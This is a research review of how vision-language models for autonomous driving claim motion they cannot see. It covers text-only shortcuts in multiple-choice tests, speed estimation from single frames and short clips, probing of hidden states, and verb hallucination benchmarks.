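Even when a test's answers are balanced, their wording can give away the correct one. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) found this at Zoox, a self-driving car company, in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. Instead of single frames, they used 10-second bird's-eye videos, with equal numbers of each manoeuvre. Gemini 2.5 turned the correct label into a sentence and then wrote three wrong options. Kulgod and colleagues checked that the correct answer appeared equally often in each position, and they inspected a sample by hand for obvious giveaways such as length.

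A small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, did no better than chance on these questions when the video was blank. After training on questions of this kind, it scored 91.9%, still with a blank video, which is 66.9 points above chance. The wrong options evidently differed from the correct ones in some way that people had missed but the model could learn.

To fix this, they took the wrong options from the correct answers to other videos, so that all four options were written in the same way. A model trained on the new questions scored 27.9% with a blank video, only 2.9 points above chance. With the real video, it scored 75.7%, compared with 93.8% for the model trained and tested on the old questions. Much of the earlier score may therefore have come from the wording. More extensive training, in which the model sometimes had to answer without any options, later raised the score with video to 92.1%, while the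 score with a blank video remained low.

The 66.9 and 2.9 points refer to questions without the option "agent not visible". When that option was included but wrong, the model trained on the old questions picked the correct manoeuvre 64.7% of the time with a blank video, while the retrained model did so only 0.2% of the time. When "agent not visible" was the right answer, the retrained model chose it every time. So the model used that answer once the wording no longer helped and the training included cases where it was correct.

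The untrained model's blind score did not reveal this shortcut. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports a similar result for two general visual benchmarks. Without images, an untrained language model scored 24.2% on one and 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of the other. Training on the text of the questions added 5.4 points on the first and 13.6 on the second.

How well models can answer from the text alone varies a lot between datasets. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of questions about videos of traffic accidents. On MM-AU, where chance is 20%, four VLMs averaged 53.3% without the video and 48.6% with it. One answer pattern was correct 234 times in that dataset, and in one example all the models tested without the video chose a wrong option that closely resembled it. On SUTD-TrafficQA,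 however, the video raised average accuracy from 30.9% to 42.7%.

A model can also score well without the image because its other inputs contain real evidence of motion. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the image from a model that predicts the ego vehicle's path. Its average error on nuScenes rose only from 0.311 to 0.333 m, or 7.1%. The text prompt still included the car's current state and its history over the previous three seconds, which are a good basis for predicting the next three. In a simulator, where the model's decisions affected what happened next, removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6%. In one run without the image, the model did not react to a stationary car in its path.

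### Why a confident guess pays

The CaptionQA benchmark gives "cannot answer" some credit, though less than a usually correct guess would earn, whereas plain accuracy gives it none. Always answering "moving forward" in the invented example above averages 0.74. If a wrong answer cost *k* points instead of none, the guess would be worth

0.74 − 0.26*k*

on average, so "cannot tell" would become the better answer only when *k* was above about 2.8. The accuracy scores in these studies have no such penalty.

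Grading longer answers can have the same effect. DriveBench's rubric for open-ended perception answers reserves 20 of its 100 points for motion, such as speeding up or slowing down, and gives none of them to an answer that predicts no motion. GPT-4o lost all 20 points when it answered "What are the important objects in the current scene?" by listing trucks, buildings, road signs and a pedestrian, even though the question does not ask about motion.

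Test scores do not change a model unless its developers train or select it on them. But ordinary training has a similar weakness, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. The training loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image, and show that the difference in loss is

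H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the image V. Their difference is the information the image adds.

For the invented manoeuvre counts above, the uncertainty without the image is about 1.19 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if all five tags were equally common. The imbalance therefore roughly halves the most a model could gain from the image. The gain is smaller if the frame does not fully determine the manoeuvre, and zero if the frame contains no information about it. The same reasoning applies to choosing between "braking" and "stopped" in a caption, because captioning models usually train on the same kind of loss.

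The other part of the argument is that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten base models questions with a blank image or the wrong image. Before any further training, the models responded as if they had the right evidence in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In a side experiment, directly rewarding a model for telling the right image from wrong ones barely changed this rate, which suggests that the lack of examples of declining to answer matters more than the small difference in loss. Training a model to decline is a separate problem with its own drawbacks.

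### From set questions to free captions

Some of these shortcuts cannot affect a caption. A captioning task has no answer options whose wording could reveal the correct answer, and the prompt does not normally include the car's recent speed. A question about "moving status" with three moving options also practically forces a motion claim. Error rates on set questions are therefore a poor estimate of how often free captions contain unsupported motion claims.

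Open-ended answers are closer to captions, but the evidence on them is mixed. In DriveBench, GPT-4o's scores on open-ended prediction and planning questions with a black image were about 96% of its scores with a clean one. But Qwen2-VL 72B's score on the prediction questions fell from 49.4 to 5.6 points with the black image. Since the grader often failed to notice invented evidence, GPT-4o's high score may reflect the grader's lapses as much as the model's behaviour. Outside driving, *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) tested models on open-ended and multiple-choice medical questions without the scans. The models rarely acknowledged that the image was missing and tended to guess common body parts.

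Xie and colleagues also print eight answers to the question about important objects, from four models and two scenes with damaged images. Although the models were prompted to pay attention to motion, including speed and acceleration, six answers list objects without claiming that anything is moving. The other two describe vehicles as "parked or moving slowly" and as "moving". Eight examples are far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that models often leave motion out when the question allows it.

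The type of error may also differ. A model that favours the common answer will say that a car is "going ahead" and miss the turns, as GPT-4o did with some of the cars that Xie and colleagues excluded. The imbalance can therefore explain a caption in which a parked or waiting car is "driving down the road". It explains "the car ahead is braking" or "the driver intends to turn" less well, because these events are less common. For those captions, the language prior would have to depend on the scene or the preceding words, with lit brake lights making "braking" likely and a junction making "turning" likely. DriveBench's questions about moving status cannot test the braking case, because none of their options describes a change of speed.

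## Estimating speed from one frame and from five

Winter and colleagues came closer than DriveBench to testing claims about braking. They asked VLMs to estimate speed and checked the answers against the recorded movement of the vehicles in nuScenes.

They set the model three tasks. The first was to give the type and speed of another vehicle, marked with a green box. The second was to give the ego vehicle's current speed. The third was to say how fast the ego vehicle should drive over the next few seconds, and the correct answer was its recorded speed 3 s later. There were three answer formats: a choice of "stopped" (below 1.8 km/h), "slow" (up to 18 km/h) or "moderate" (anything faster); a choice of "stopped" or "moving"; and a number in km/h. The model received either the current frame alone or five frames, 0.5 s apart, ending with the current one.

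Winter and colleagues ran the main test on ten open-weight VLMs, whose parameters anyone can download, without training them for it. They studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 separately because its developers had already trained it on driving data, some of it derived from nuScenes. Alpamayo-1.5 is a vision-language-action model, so it can output a path for the car as well as text. No format included a "cannot tell" option, and a refusal counted as a failure.

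None of the tasks directly tests whether a model can recognize braking, but a model that cannot estimate a car's speed has little basis for describing the car as slowing down.

### One frame, three answer formats

Only one model did better than chance at classifying the ego vehicle's speed from a single frame. Qwen3-VL had a macro-F1 of 40.4%, compared with 33.3% for random guesses that follow the actual mix of classes. For numerical estimates, the smallest mean absolute error (MAE) was 14.9 km/h, from Cosmos-Reason1. Answering 20.2 km/h, the median speed in the test data, for every frame would have given an MAE of 10.5 km/h. The models had no access to this median, but a model that could estimate speed from the image should still easily achieve a lower error.

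| Model | Three classes, macro-F1 (%) | Two classes, macro-F1 (%) | Number, MAE (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 40.4 | 56.0 | 19.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason1 | 31.4 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| MiniCPM-V | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| InternVL2.5 | 28.3 | 37.1 | 15.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.9 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| InternVL2 | 23.2 | 18.5 | 15.9 |
| LLaVA-Video | 23.0 | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 22.9 | 25.9 | 19.0 |
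| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.7 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 15.3 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Random guesses | 33.3 | 50.0 | – |
| Always "moderate", "moving" or 20.2 km/h | 23.9 | 45.5 | 10.5 |

Seven of the ten models had a two-class macro-F1 between 14.2% and 18.5%. With the car stopped in 16.6% of the frames, a model that answers "stopped" every time is right 16.6 times in 100 and wrong 83.4 times, and it misses no stopped frame, so

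F1(stopped) = 2 × 16.6 / (2 × 16.6 + 83.4 + 0) = 0.285

A model that always answers "stopped" gets an F1 of 0 for "moving", and its average F1 across the two answers is 14.2%. Always answering "moving" would give 0.909 for "moving" and 0 for "stopped", or 45.5% on average. A score near 14% therefore means that the model answered "stopped" for nearly every frame, including almost all the frames in which the car was moving. Even a model that answered "moving" for a random 5% of the frames would score about 18.5%.

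A model's default guess is not always motion, and it can change with the question format. LLaVA-1.5's three-class score of 23.9% is exactly what it would get by always answering "moderate" (faster than 18 km/h). On the same frames, its two-class score of 14.3% is consistent with answering "stopped" almost every time. When the question asked for a number, four models had an MAE of 19.0 or 19.1 km/h, and all four had a root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, of 22.7 km/h. They probably gave the same number for most frames. Zero would fit, because always answering zero gives an MAE equal to the car's average speed.

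Winter and colleagues also compared the speed class and the number that a model gave for the same input. In 18.4% of the single-frame pairs, the two flatly contradicted each other, with the model giving either "stopped" and 18 km/h or more, or "moderate" and less than 1.8 km/h. "Stopped" came with a number above 1.8 km/h in only 4.6% of cases, so most of the contradictions were presumably "moderate, 0 km/h". With five frames, the class and number still contradicted each other in 15.6% of the pairs.

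These results make it hard to say that VLMs simply favour motion. The models that Rivera and colleagues tested tended to choose "moving forward" from a list of manoeuvres, while most of these models chose "stopped" when the only alternative was "moving". A model that answers "stopped" to a question could still write in a free caption that a car "is driving down the road", if captions usually describe cars that way.

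### What four more frames add

Five frames helped less than one might expect, given that measuring speed requires at least two positions. The best three-class score for ego speed rose to 44.9%, achieved by MiniCPM-V. Qwen3-VL gained half a point, and both InternVL models did worse than with one frame. Numerical answers improved for eight of the nine models that accept several frames, but only Cosmos-Reason1 (10.2 km/h) and Qwen3-VL (10.4 km/h) did better than the constant answer, both narrowly.

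Six of the models also received the five frames with the first four in random order, and usually scored about the same as with the correct order. Frame order need not matter much for estimating speed, since the distance between the views is informative in any order. It matters more for detecting braking, which depends on whether the steps between frames get shorter or longer. A model could work out the order by assuming that the car drives forwards, but nothing in these results suggests that the models do so.

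*EgoDyn-Bench* (Schäfer, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with questions about 3-second driving clips. Qwen3-VL-8B's balanced accuracy (the share of each class it got right, averaged over the classes) was 33.5% without any image, 37.0% with one frame, 38.9% with ten and 39.0% with the ten frames in random order.

One frame improved the consistency of Qwen3-VL's answers. Schäfer and colleagues checked, for instance, whether the model's answers combined driving straight with a large change of heading. The consistency score rose from 20.0 without an image to 97.4 with one frame, but the second figure is higher than the paper's own formula allows, so only the direction of the change is safe to use. However, the frame rarely made the answers about the car's motion more accurate, and a model that always chose the same uneventful answers would also be consistent.

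Some evidence suggests a larger benefit from extra frames. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) report that the performance of more than 25 VLMs rose by 31.5% from one frame to three or four and then levelled off. However, their overall score also covers traffic lights and bends in the road, and extra frames may help a model see these without giving it any information about motion.

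### Information that the answers leave out

A wrong answer about speed could mean that the model never extracted the relevant information from the images, or that it did so and failed to use it. Winter and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish between the two. As a VLM processes a prompt, each layer of its language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They ran 6,000 training frames through each of six VLMs, without changing the models, and saved the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, just before the answer would begin. They compressed this to a list *h* of 128 numbers and fitted a weighted sum for each speed class *c*:

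score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

The class with the highest score is the probe's answer. They then tested the probes on scenes that were not in the training data. These are the macro-F1 scores for ego speed, in percent:

| Model | One frame, written answer | One frame, probe | Five frames, written answer | Five frames, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1 | 31.4 | 59.6 | 33.1 | 82.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 22.9 | 62.3 | 36.2 | 75.3 |
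| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.7 | 60.5 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 40.4 | 61.3 | 40.9 | 77.3 |
| LLaVA-Video | 23.0 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 74.1 |
| InternVL2.5 | 28.3 | 57.7 | 23.4 | 75.9 |

Even with one frame, every probe did far better than the same model's written answers. The extra frames also helped the probes much more consistently than they helped the written answers. With five frames, probes that predict a number had an MAE of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h in the three models tested, compared with 10.2 to 16.8 km/h for the numbers the models wrote.

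The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLMs. Each probe was trained on 6,000 labelled nuScenes frames, so it could learn what the picture usually looks like when this particular car is stopped, slow or faster. The VLMs answered without any examples. But this cannot fully explain the gap, which remained when the prompt stated the true speed and the model only had to compare it with the class limits. With one frame and the true speed, the probes scored 95.4% to 97.1%, while the written answers of the same six models scored 37.2% to 78.8%.

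Researchers have found similar gaps for other visual information. *CueClash* (2026) reports that a probe of Qwen3-VL's hidden states recovered far more depth information than appeared in the depth maps the model drew. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested small VLMs on pairs of simulated road images that differed in only one respect. It calls a wrong answer a "perceptual failure" if a linear probe cannot find the information in the model, and a "cognitive failure" if the probe can.

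One question was which of a truck's turn signals was on. At 5 m, InternVL3.5 answered at close to chance level even though a probe of its last layer was almost perfect, which is a clear cognitive failure. At 20 m or more, the vision encoders kept too little information for any of the models to recover the answer. Another question was which way a pedestrian was walking. The probes did poorly on it in nearly every layer, even at short range, so the failure was mostly perceptual. Caption errors about turn signals and about walking direction may therefore need different remedies.

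A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) and Winter and colleagues both acknowledge this limit of their own probes. Theodoridis and colleagues took the direction that a probe had learned and added it to the model's activations while the model described an image. In one case, this changed a truck's blinker from left to right in the description, while the rest of the scene stayed much the same. The model had evidently been using that direction to write its description. The same intervention did not work for a pedestrian's or bicycle's direction of movement, and nobody appears to have tried it for speed.

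One possible cause of the gap is that the language prior overrides visual information in the model's later layers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures in which the number of things to count differed from the familiar number. When Qwen models answered with the familiar number, probes of a middle layer had favoured the correct one in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Winter and colleagues also found that speed was often easiest to decode before the last layer. But the scores in the table come from the last layer, so much of the information about speed was still there when the model began to answer.

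### Motion or scenery?

The probes scored about 60% from a single frame. They may have used motion blur, but the frame also shows the type of road, the traffic and the lights, which are related to how fast cars usually go there.

*ISA²* (Herranz-Perdiguero and López-Sastre, 2018), an older system, predicts a suitable speed from a single image. Its training target was the speed at which a careful driver had actually driven, so the task also amounts to guessing the car's speed. In one version, a network labelled each pixel by what it showed, and a linear regression predicted the speed from how much of the picture each label covered and roughly where. The regression therefore relied on the scenery and had no direct access to blur. On an urban test drive near Madrid, with an average speed of 19.6 km/h, the MAE was 6.0 km/h.

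The system's errors are consistent with guessing speed from the scenery. It reduced its estimate to zero at red lights, but behind stationary cars, where it should also have predicted a stop, it only lowered the estimate. On motorways, a similar model overestimated the speed when the driver slowed to take an exit, because nothing in the picture showed that the driver meant to leave.

The VLM probes may work similarly. With one frame, they scored only 1.3 to 4.0 points lower when predicting the speed class 3 s later than when predicting the current one, compared with 9.3 to 16.1 points lower with five frames. Scenery often changes little in 3 s, whereas the car's speed can change a lot. If the single-frame probes relied mainly on blur, they should have lost more accuracy when predicting the later speed. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two tasks use slightly different sets of frames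 and a score of 60% cannot fall as far as a higher score.

The written answers fit this explanation too. With a single frame, nine of the ten models had a higher three-class score for the speed 3 s ahead than for the current speed. Winter and colleagues warn against comparing scores between tasks, but the mix of classes is almost the same in both. For the future speed, the models were asked how fast the car *should* drive, which can be partly inferred from the road, whereas for the current speed they were asked how fast it *is* driving.

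Separating motion from scenery would require pictures of the same place taken at different speeds, with and without blur. Theodoridis and colleagues built matched pairs of this kind for other concepts, but none of these studies built them for speed. If the signal is mostly scenery, a model that reported it perfectly would still be guessing a car's speed from how fast cars usually go on such a road. It would often be right, but it would tend to fail on a car that has stopped for a reason outside the frame.

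### The other vehicle

Estimating another vehicle's speed is the task closest to claiming "the car ahead is braking," and the probes found little information about that speed. From one frame, the best three-class score was 43.3%, and the probes scored between 25.6% and 38.9%, close to chance. With five frames, the probes scored between 29.1% and 49.7%. In Theodoridis and colleagues' terms, this looks mostly like a perceptual failure, while the errors about ego speed include a large cognitive one.

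The models were not simply looking at the wrong vehicle. Putting the green box in all five frames, not just the last, changed the average score by −0.6 points, and the models named the vehicle's type correctly 74.2% of the time. (They had a strong tendency to say "car", which was usually right.)

Asking about the other vehicle did not help the model represent that vehicle's speed either. Probes for the other vehicle's speed had a median score of 52.5% when the prompt asked about the ego vehicle, but only 39.2% when it asked about the other vehicle. Winter and colleagues suggest that movement across the whole scene, which comes mostly from the ego vehicle's motion, serves as a reference for the motion of both vehicles.

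The best numerical estimate from a single frame had an MAE of 10.8 km/h, compared with 11.7 km/h for always answering 0.7 km/h. The constant answer does so well because over half of the marked vehicles were standing still. In the two-class format, four of the ten models scored within a point of 35.1%, the score for answering "stopped" every time.

### When the prompt states the speed

Stating the ego vehicle's true speed in the prompt improved the ego-speed answers of all ten models. For instance, Qwen3-VL's single-frame score rose from 40.4% to 78.8%. LLaVA-1.5 reached only 30.2%, although the prompt contained everything needed for a perfect score.

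Winter and colleagues then replaced the true speed with one from a wrong class. The median score of six models fell to 11% for current speed and 19% for the speed 3 s ahead. A model that always followed the false number would score 0% on current speed, so these models must have followed it in most cases. This is reasonable with one frame, which rarely shows enough to refute the number. With five frames, the models could have noticed, for example, that the view stayed the same while the prompt gave a speed of 40 km/h, but the extra frames did not generally help.

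Supplying the ego vehicle's speed also affected answers about other vehicles. Without it, the models' numerical estimates from one frame correlated about equally with the other vehicle's true speed (0.27) and the ego vehicle's (0.29). With it, the correlation with the ego vehicle's speed rose to 0.77, while the correlation with the other vehicle's true speed rose only to 0.32. Accurate telemetry can therefore support a claim about the ego vehicle's motion and, in the same answer, lead the model to make a false claim about another car's.

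Systems that plan a car's path similarly rely on the speed they are given. He and colleagues found that removing the image from one such model barely increased its error on nuScenes. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a similar result for a planner called VAD. Blank images hardly affected its planned path, but a false speed of 100 m/s produced wildly impractical paths. A small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command, but no images, had an average error of 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually good enough.

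In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Alpamayo-1.5 could have information about a hazard and still fail to act on it. They used pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the car's lane. A linear decoder used the model's visual activations to distinguish the two with an AUC of 0.998 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet 58.1% of the planned paths entered the obstacle's space. In a separate test on real clips, removing the car's motion history changed its planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

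The model's written reasoning had little effect on the plan either. When Cercola and colleagues turned a vehicle sideways that was stopped 8 m ahead, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 m. A sentence such as "the car must stop for the vehicle ahead" is therefore poor evidence of what the car is about to do, even when the same model produces both the sentence and the planned path.

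### Training a model to report speed

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 20,275 five-frame samples from the nuScenes training data. They used QLoRA, which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The macro-F1 of its written answers about ego speed rose from 40.9% to 90.1% (89.5% in another table in the paper). Training a version to give numbers reduced the mean absolute error from 10.4 to 2.9 km/h.

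Training only the language model gave 89.0%, nearly as much as training the whole model, which suggests that the model mainly had to learn to output information it already contained. However, training only the vision encoder gave 87.6%, and training the whole model raised the probe score from 77.3% to 89.0%, so the information itself probably became clearer too. Answers about other vehicles improved from 30.5% to 71.0%, but the MAE was still 8.8 km/h after training on numbers.

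Even after training, frame order made little difference. Shuffling the earlier frames lowered the score for current speed from 89.5% to 86.4% and the score for the speed 3 s ahead from 72.4% to 72.2%.

The improvement did not always carry over to other formats. After training on the three classes, the model's numeric estimates had an MAE of 15.5 km/h, which was worse than before training. Training on numbers did carry over to the classes, where the model scored 88.7%. But the numbers were coarse. The model used only 44 different whole numbers for ego speed, and 82% of those above zero were even. Since training on the classes did not teach the model to give matching numbers, it may not correct motion claims in captions either.

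Training a model for driving also doesn't ensure that its written answers reflect the speed information it encodes. Before further training, Alpamayo-1.5 had a probe score of 60.7% for other vehicles' speed, well above Qwen3-VL's 41.1%, but its written answers scored only 29.7%. For ego speed, its probe scored 74.4% and its written answers 44.3%. Fine-tuning raised the written scores to 52.9% for other vehicles' speed and 79.4% for ego speed.

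All of this fine-tuning used five frames. A model that has learned to give a speed every time might do so just as readily for a single photograph, where the right response is usually that the speed can't be determined from the picture. The training data contained no examples of that response.

### Larger models and free captions

The models in the main test have roughly 4 to 10 billion parameters, and all the images came from one front camera in one dataset. Larger models may do better, but the available results suggest only a modest gain. On the questions about 3-second clips, Schäfer and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 45.2% for GPT-5.1 and 47.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A conventional program for tracking camera motion could answer six of the question types, and on those it scored 63.8%, compared with 59.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI and Google have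 since released stronger models.

The larger uncertainty is about free captions, which can omit speed or make claims about braking and turning that these tasks did not cover. For a more direct test, one could ask the same models to write free captions for the nuScenes frames in which the ego vehicle was stopped, about 900 of the 5,419, and count the captions that say the car is driving.

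## Testing whether models name actions that are not in the picture

Researchers have also tested motion claims outside driving by asking VLMs what people in photographs are doing. Most earlier hallucination tests asked about objects. The widely used POPE test, for example, asks whether a certain object is in the image, and the model answers yes or no. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked about verbs instead in *Verb Mirage*, which was, to their knowledge, the first study of verb hallucination. They found the problem severe in most of the leading models of the time.

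### Objects that call up their usual verbs

*Verb Mirage* took its images from two collections. HICO contains photographs labeled with what people are doing with objects, such as riding a bicycle. Charades-Ego contains videos of everyday activities at home. The questions were either yes-or-no or multiple-choice.

The most informative pictures contain the object that usually goes with a verb, but not the action. When the object was present, the models tended to have high recall and low precision, where

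recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

and TP, FN and FP are the numbers of actions correctly reported, missed and wrongly reported. In an invented example, a woman stands beside a bicycle, and the model must answer yes or no to ten things that people do with bicycles, two of which are true. If it says yes to eight of them, including the two true ones, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 25%.

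Questions about objects can produce the opposite pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, report that LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 79.6% on POPE, meaning it missed a fair number of objects but rarely invented one. A good score on an object test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid naming actions that are not in the picture.

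The likely cause is that models learn which verbs go with which objects. *InstrAct* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Hendricks and Nematzadeh that models trained on images and text tend to understand verbs from the objects present, much more than from how those objects relate to each other. In *CrossHOI-Bench*, Lei, Wang and Tan (2025) report that Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose "hop on elephant" as a description of a photograph of a person already riding an elephant. Lei and colleagues suggest that the model was relying on its language prior or on common pairings of objects and actions.

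By analogy, a car near a stop line could lead a model to write "slowing", because most text about stop lines describes cars slowing down or stopping at them. None of these studies tested this extension to road scenes. The car could equally be standing at the line or pulling away from it. As with the elephant, a reader who checked only the caption's nouns against the picture would find nothing wrong.

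### Actions that the picture does not settle

The image contradicts the verb in the elephant example, but many other pictures don't show clearly which verb is right, and the labels don't always reflect this. Lei and colleagues checked 200 random test images from HICO-DET, a version of HICO that also marks where the people and objects are. In 12 of them, the frame fitted more than one stage or direction of an action. For example, a person with a frisbee near one hand could be catching it or throwing it, but the only label was "catch". In another 29, an action such as inspecting a hair dryer was plausible, but the image had too little evidence to confirm it. Together these make up 20.5% of the sample.

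If a model answers "throw" for the frisbee, its claim is unsupported but may be true, and a test that relies on the label counts it as false. Labels can also omit actions that are plainly visible. Lei and colleagues found incomplete action labels for 49 of the 200 images. If the answers marked wrong in *Verb Mirage* include cases like these, its precision scores are somewhat too low. In the bicycle example, counting one true action missing from the labels as correct would raise the precision from 25% to 37.5%.

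The labels in Charades-Ego describe actions in a video, so a single frame may not be enough to confirm its label. A model can then get credit for guessing correctly.

*CrossHOI-Bench* accepts both answers when a frame is ambiguous. If a person is standing halfway between a boat and the shore, "board boat" and "exit boat" both count as correct. This scoring is fairer, but it doesn't penalize models for claiming a direction of movement that the photograph doesn't show. An extra option such as "boarding or exiting, unclear which" would separate the models that detect the ambiguity from those that guess.

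### A held basketball and a dunk

Wang, Li and colleagues used the term "action hallucination" for a narrower error, in which a model takes a static pose for a dynamic action. Their example is a player holding a basketball whom the model describes as dunking it. They attribute the error to a lack of temporal context. (In research on video, the term covers any action that is absent from the clip, as in *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025).)

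Action hallucination is one of ten categories in their benchmark, VHBench-10. They took 2,000 images with detailed captions and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each caption to introduce one type of error, where the image allowed it. They then measured how improbable a model found each version, using its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(yₛ | y₍<ₛ₎, I))

Here N is the number of tokens in the caption, and the probabilities are the ones the model uses to write captions. The model makes an error if the false caption has the lower perplexity. If the only difference between the two captions is "holding" versus "dunking", the result depends mostly on which word the model gives a higher probability at that point.

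The researchers repeated the test with different vision encoders, and with VisionWeaver, their own system for combining several encoders.

| Vision encoder | Action errors (%) | Errors about which objects are present (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.73 | 2.04 |
| EVA-02 | 2.11 | 3.47 |
| SAM | 1.24 | 4.47 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.17 | 2.21 |
| Vary | 1.17 | 4.96 |
| DINOv2 | 0.95 | 2.81 |
| VisionWeaver | 0.51 | 1.49 |

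These rates look very low next to the results of *Verb Mirage*, but the test is easier. The model only has to choose a correct caption over one in which GPT-4o-mini has deliberately introduced an error, and that error may be one the model would never make itself. Some of the false captions may also read less naturally, so the model could reject them without the image. Vary, an encoder specialised in reading text, did suspiciously well on actions. Running the test with blank images would show how much of the score comes from the wording.

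The same paper includes a free caption that makes an unsupported motion claim. The photograph shows three skiers, two of them in the air and one of those upside down. Without VisionWeaver, the model described a single skier "flawlessly executing a triple backflip". The skier's inverted posture suggests some kind of flip, but one frame cannot show how many times a skier turns over. With VisionWeaver, the model wrote that two skiers were jumping and that one was upside down.

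Even definitions of these errors can easily slip into describing motion. VHBench-10 illustrates a position error with a car "approaching from behind" that the model places ahead of a pedestrian, and attributes the error to a misreading of motion parallax. Both the approach and the parallax would require more than one view.

### Why remedies for objects do little for verbs

Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that existing methods for reducing object hallucination did not effectively reduce verb hallucination. This makes sense if the model infers the verb from an object that is really in the picture. A method that makes the model more reliable about whether there is an elephant in the picture has nothing to correct when there is one, and it might even strengthen the association between elephants and riding or mounting.

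Wang, Li and colleagues describe two narrowly targeted remedies, neither of which is designed to help a model distinguish holding a ball from throwing it. OHD-Caps adds counterfactual training data to reduce object hallucination in CLIP. DAMRO reduces the influence of background regions that attract too much of the model's attention.

On VHBench-10, replacing CLIP with DINOv2 reduced action errors by about four-fifths but increased errors about which objects were present, which also suggests that the two kinds of error are partly separate. DINOv2 preserves fine visual detail better than CLIP, which may help with posture and hand position. For a car near a stop line, however, a better encoder could help only with cues in the frame, such as the brake lights.

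*Verb Mirage* instead proposes fine-tuning the model on verb knowledge from Pangea, which organises the action labels of many datasets into one hierarchy of verbs. The paper reports that this significantly reduced verb hallucination, though the version published in 2026 presents it as a baseline for others to improve on. Fine-tuning requires labelled actions and further training, whereas some of the methods for object hallucination only change how the model generates its answer. Fine-tuning could also make a model answer "no" more often overall. That would raise precision but make the model miss more real actions, so an evaluation also has to measure recall.

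Another risk is that the model learns which verbs are common and improves mainly on those. *HOI-R1* (Chen, Xiong and Yanai, 2025) shows signs of this. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find people and objects in HICO-DET and name the actions between them. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones. An answer counts as correct only if the action is right and the boxes around the person and object are accurate enough. Rare actions are those with few training examples.

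| Training | mAP, common actions (%) | mAP, rare actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Supervised, on labelled examples | 17.5 | 14.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, on scored answers | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 16.0 |

Supervised training more than doubled the model's score for common actions but raised its score for rare ones by only about half. Before training, the model scored slightly higher on rare actions than on common ones, but afterwards it scored lower on the rare ones. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning what people usually do with each object. That helps on HICO-DET because, as Lei and colleagues found, its training and test images have almost the same mix of actions. In a road caption, it would make the model more likely to use the usual verb for a car at a stop line.

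### Newer models on the same photographs

Lei and colleagues tested more recent models on 1,274 of the harder test images from HICO-DET. They wrote a question for each image with four possible actions, more than one of which could be correct. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B helped to find wrong options, and four people checked the final choices. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was also one of the models tested, but it scored about the same on a sample of questions screened without its help. In the version below, a box marked the person the question was about, so the model didn't have to find them.

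| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 79.9 | 54.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 77.5 | 38.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.9 | 57.9 |

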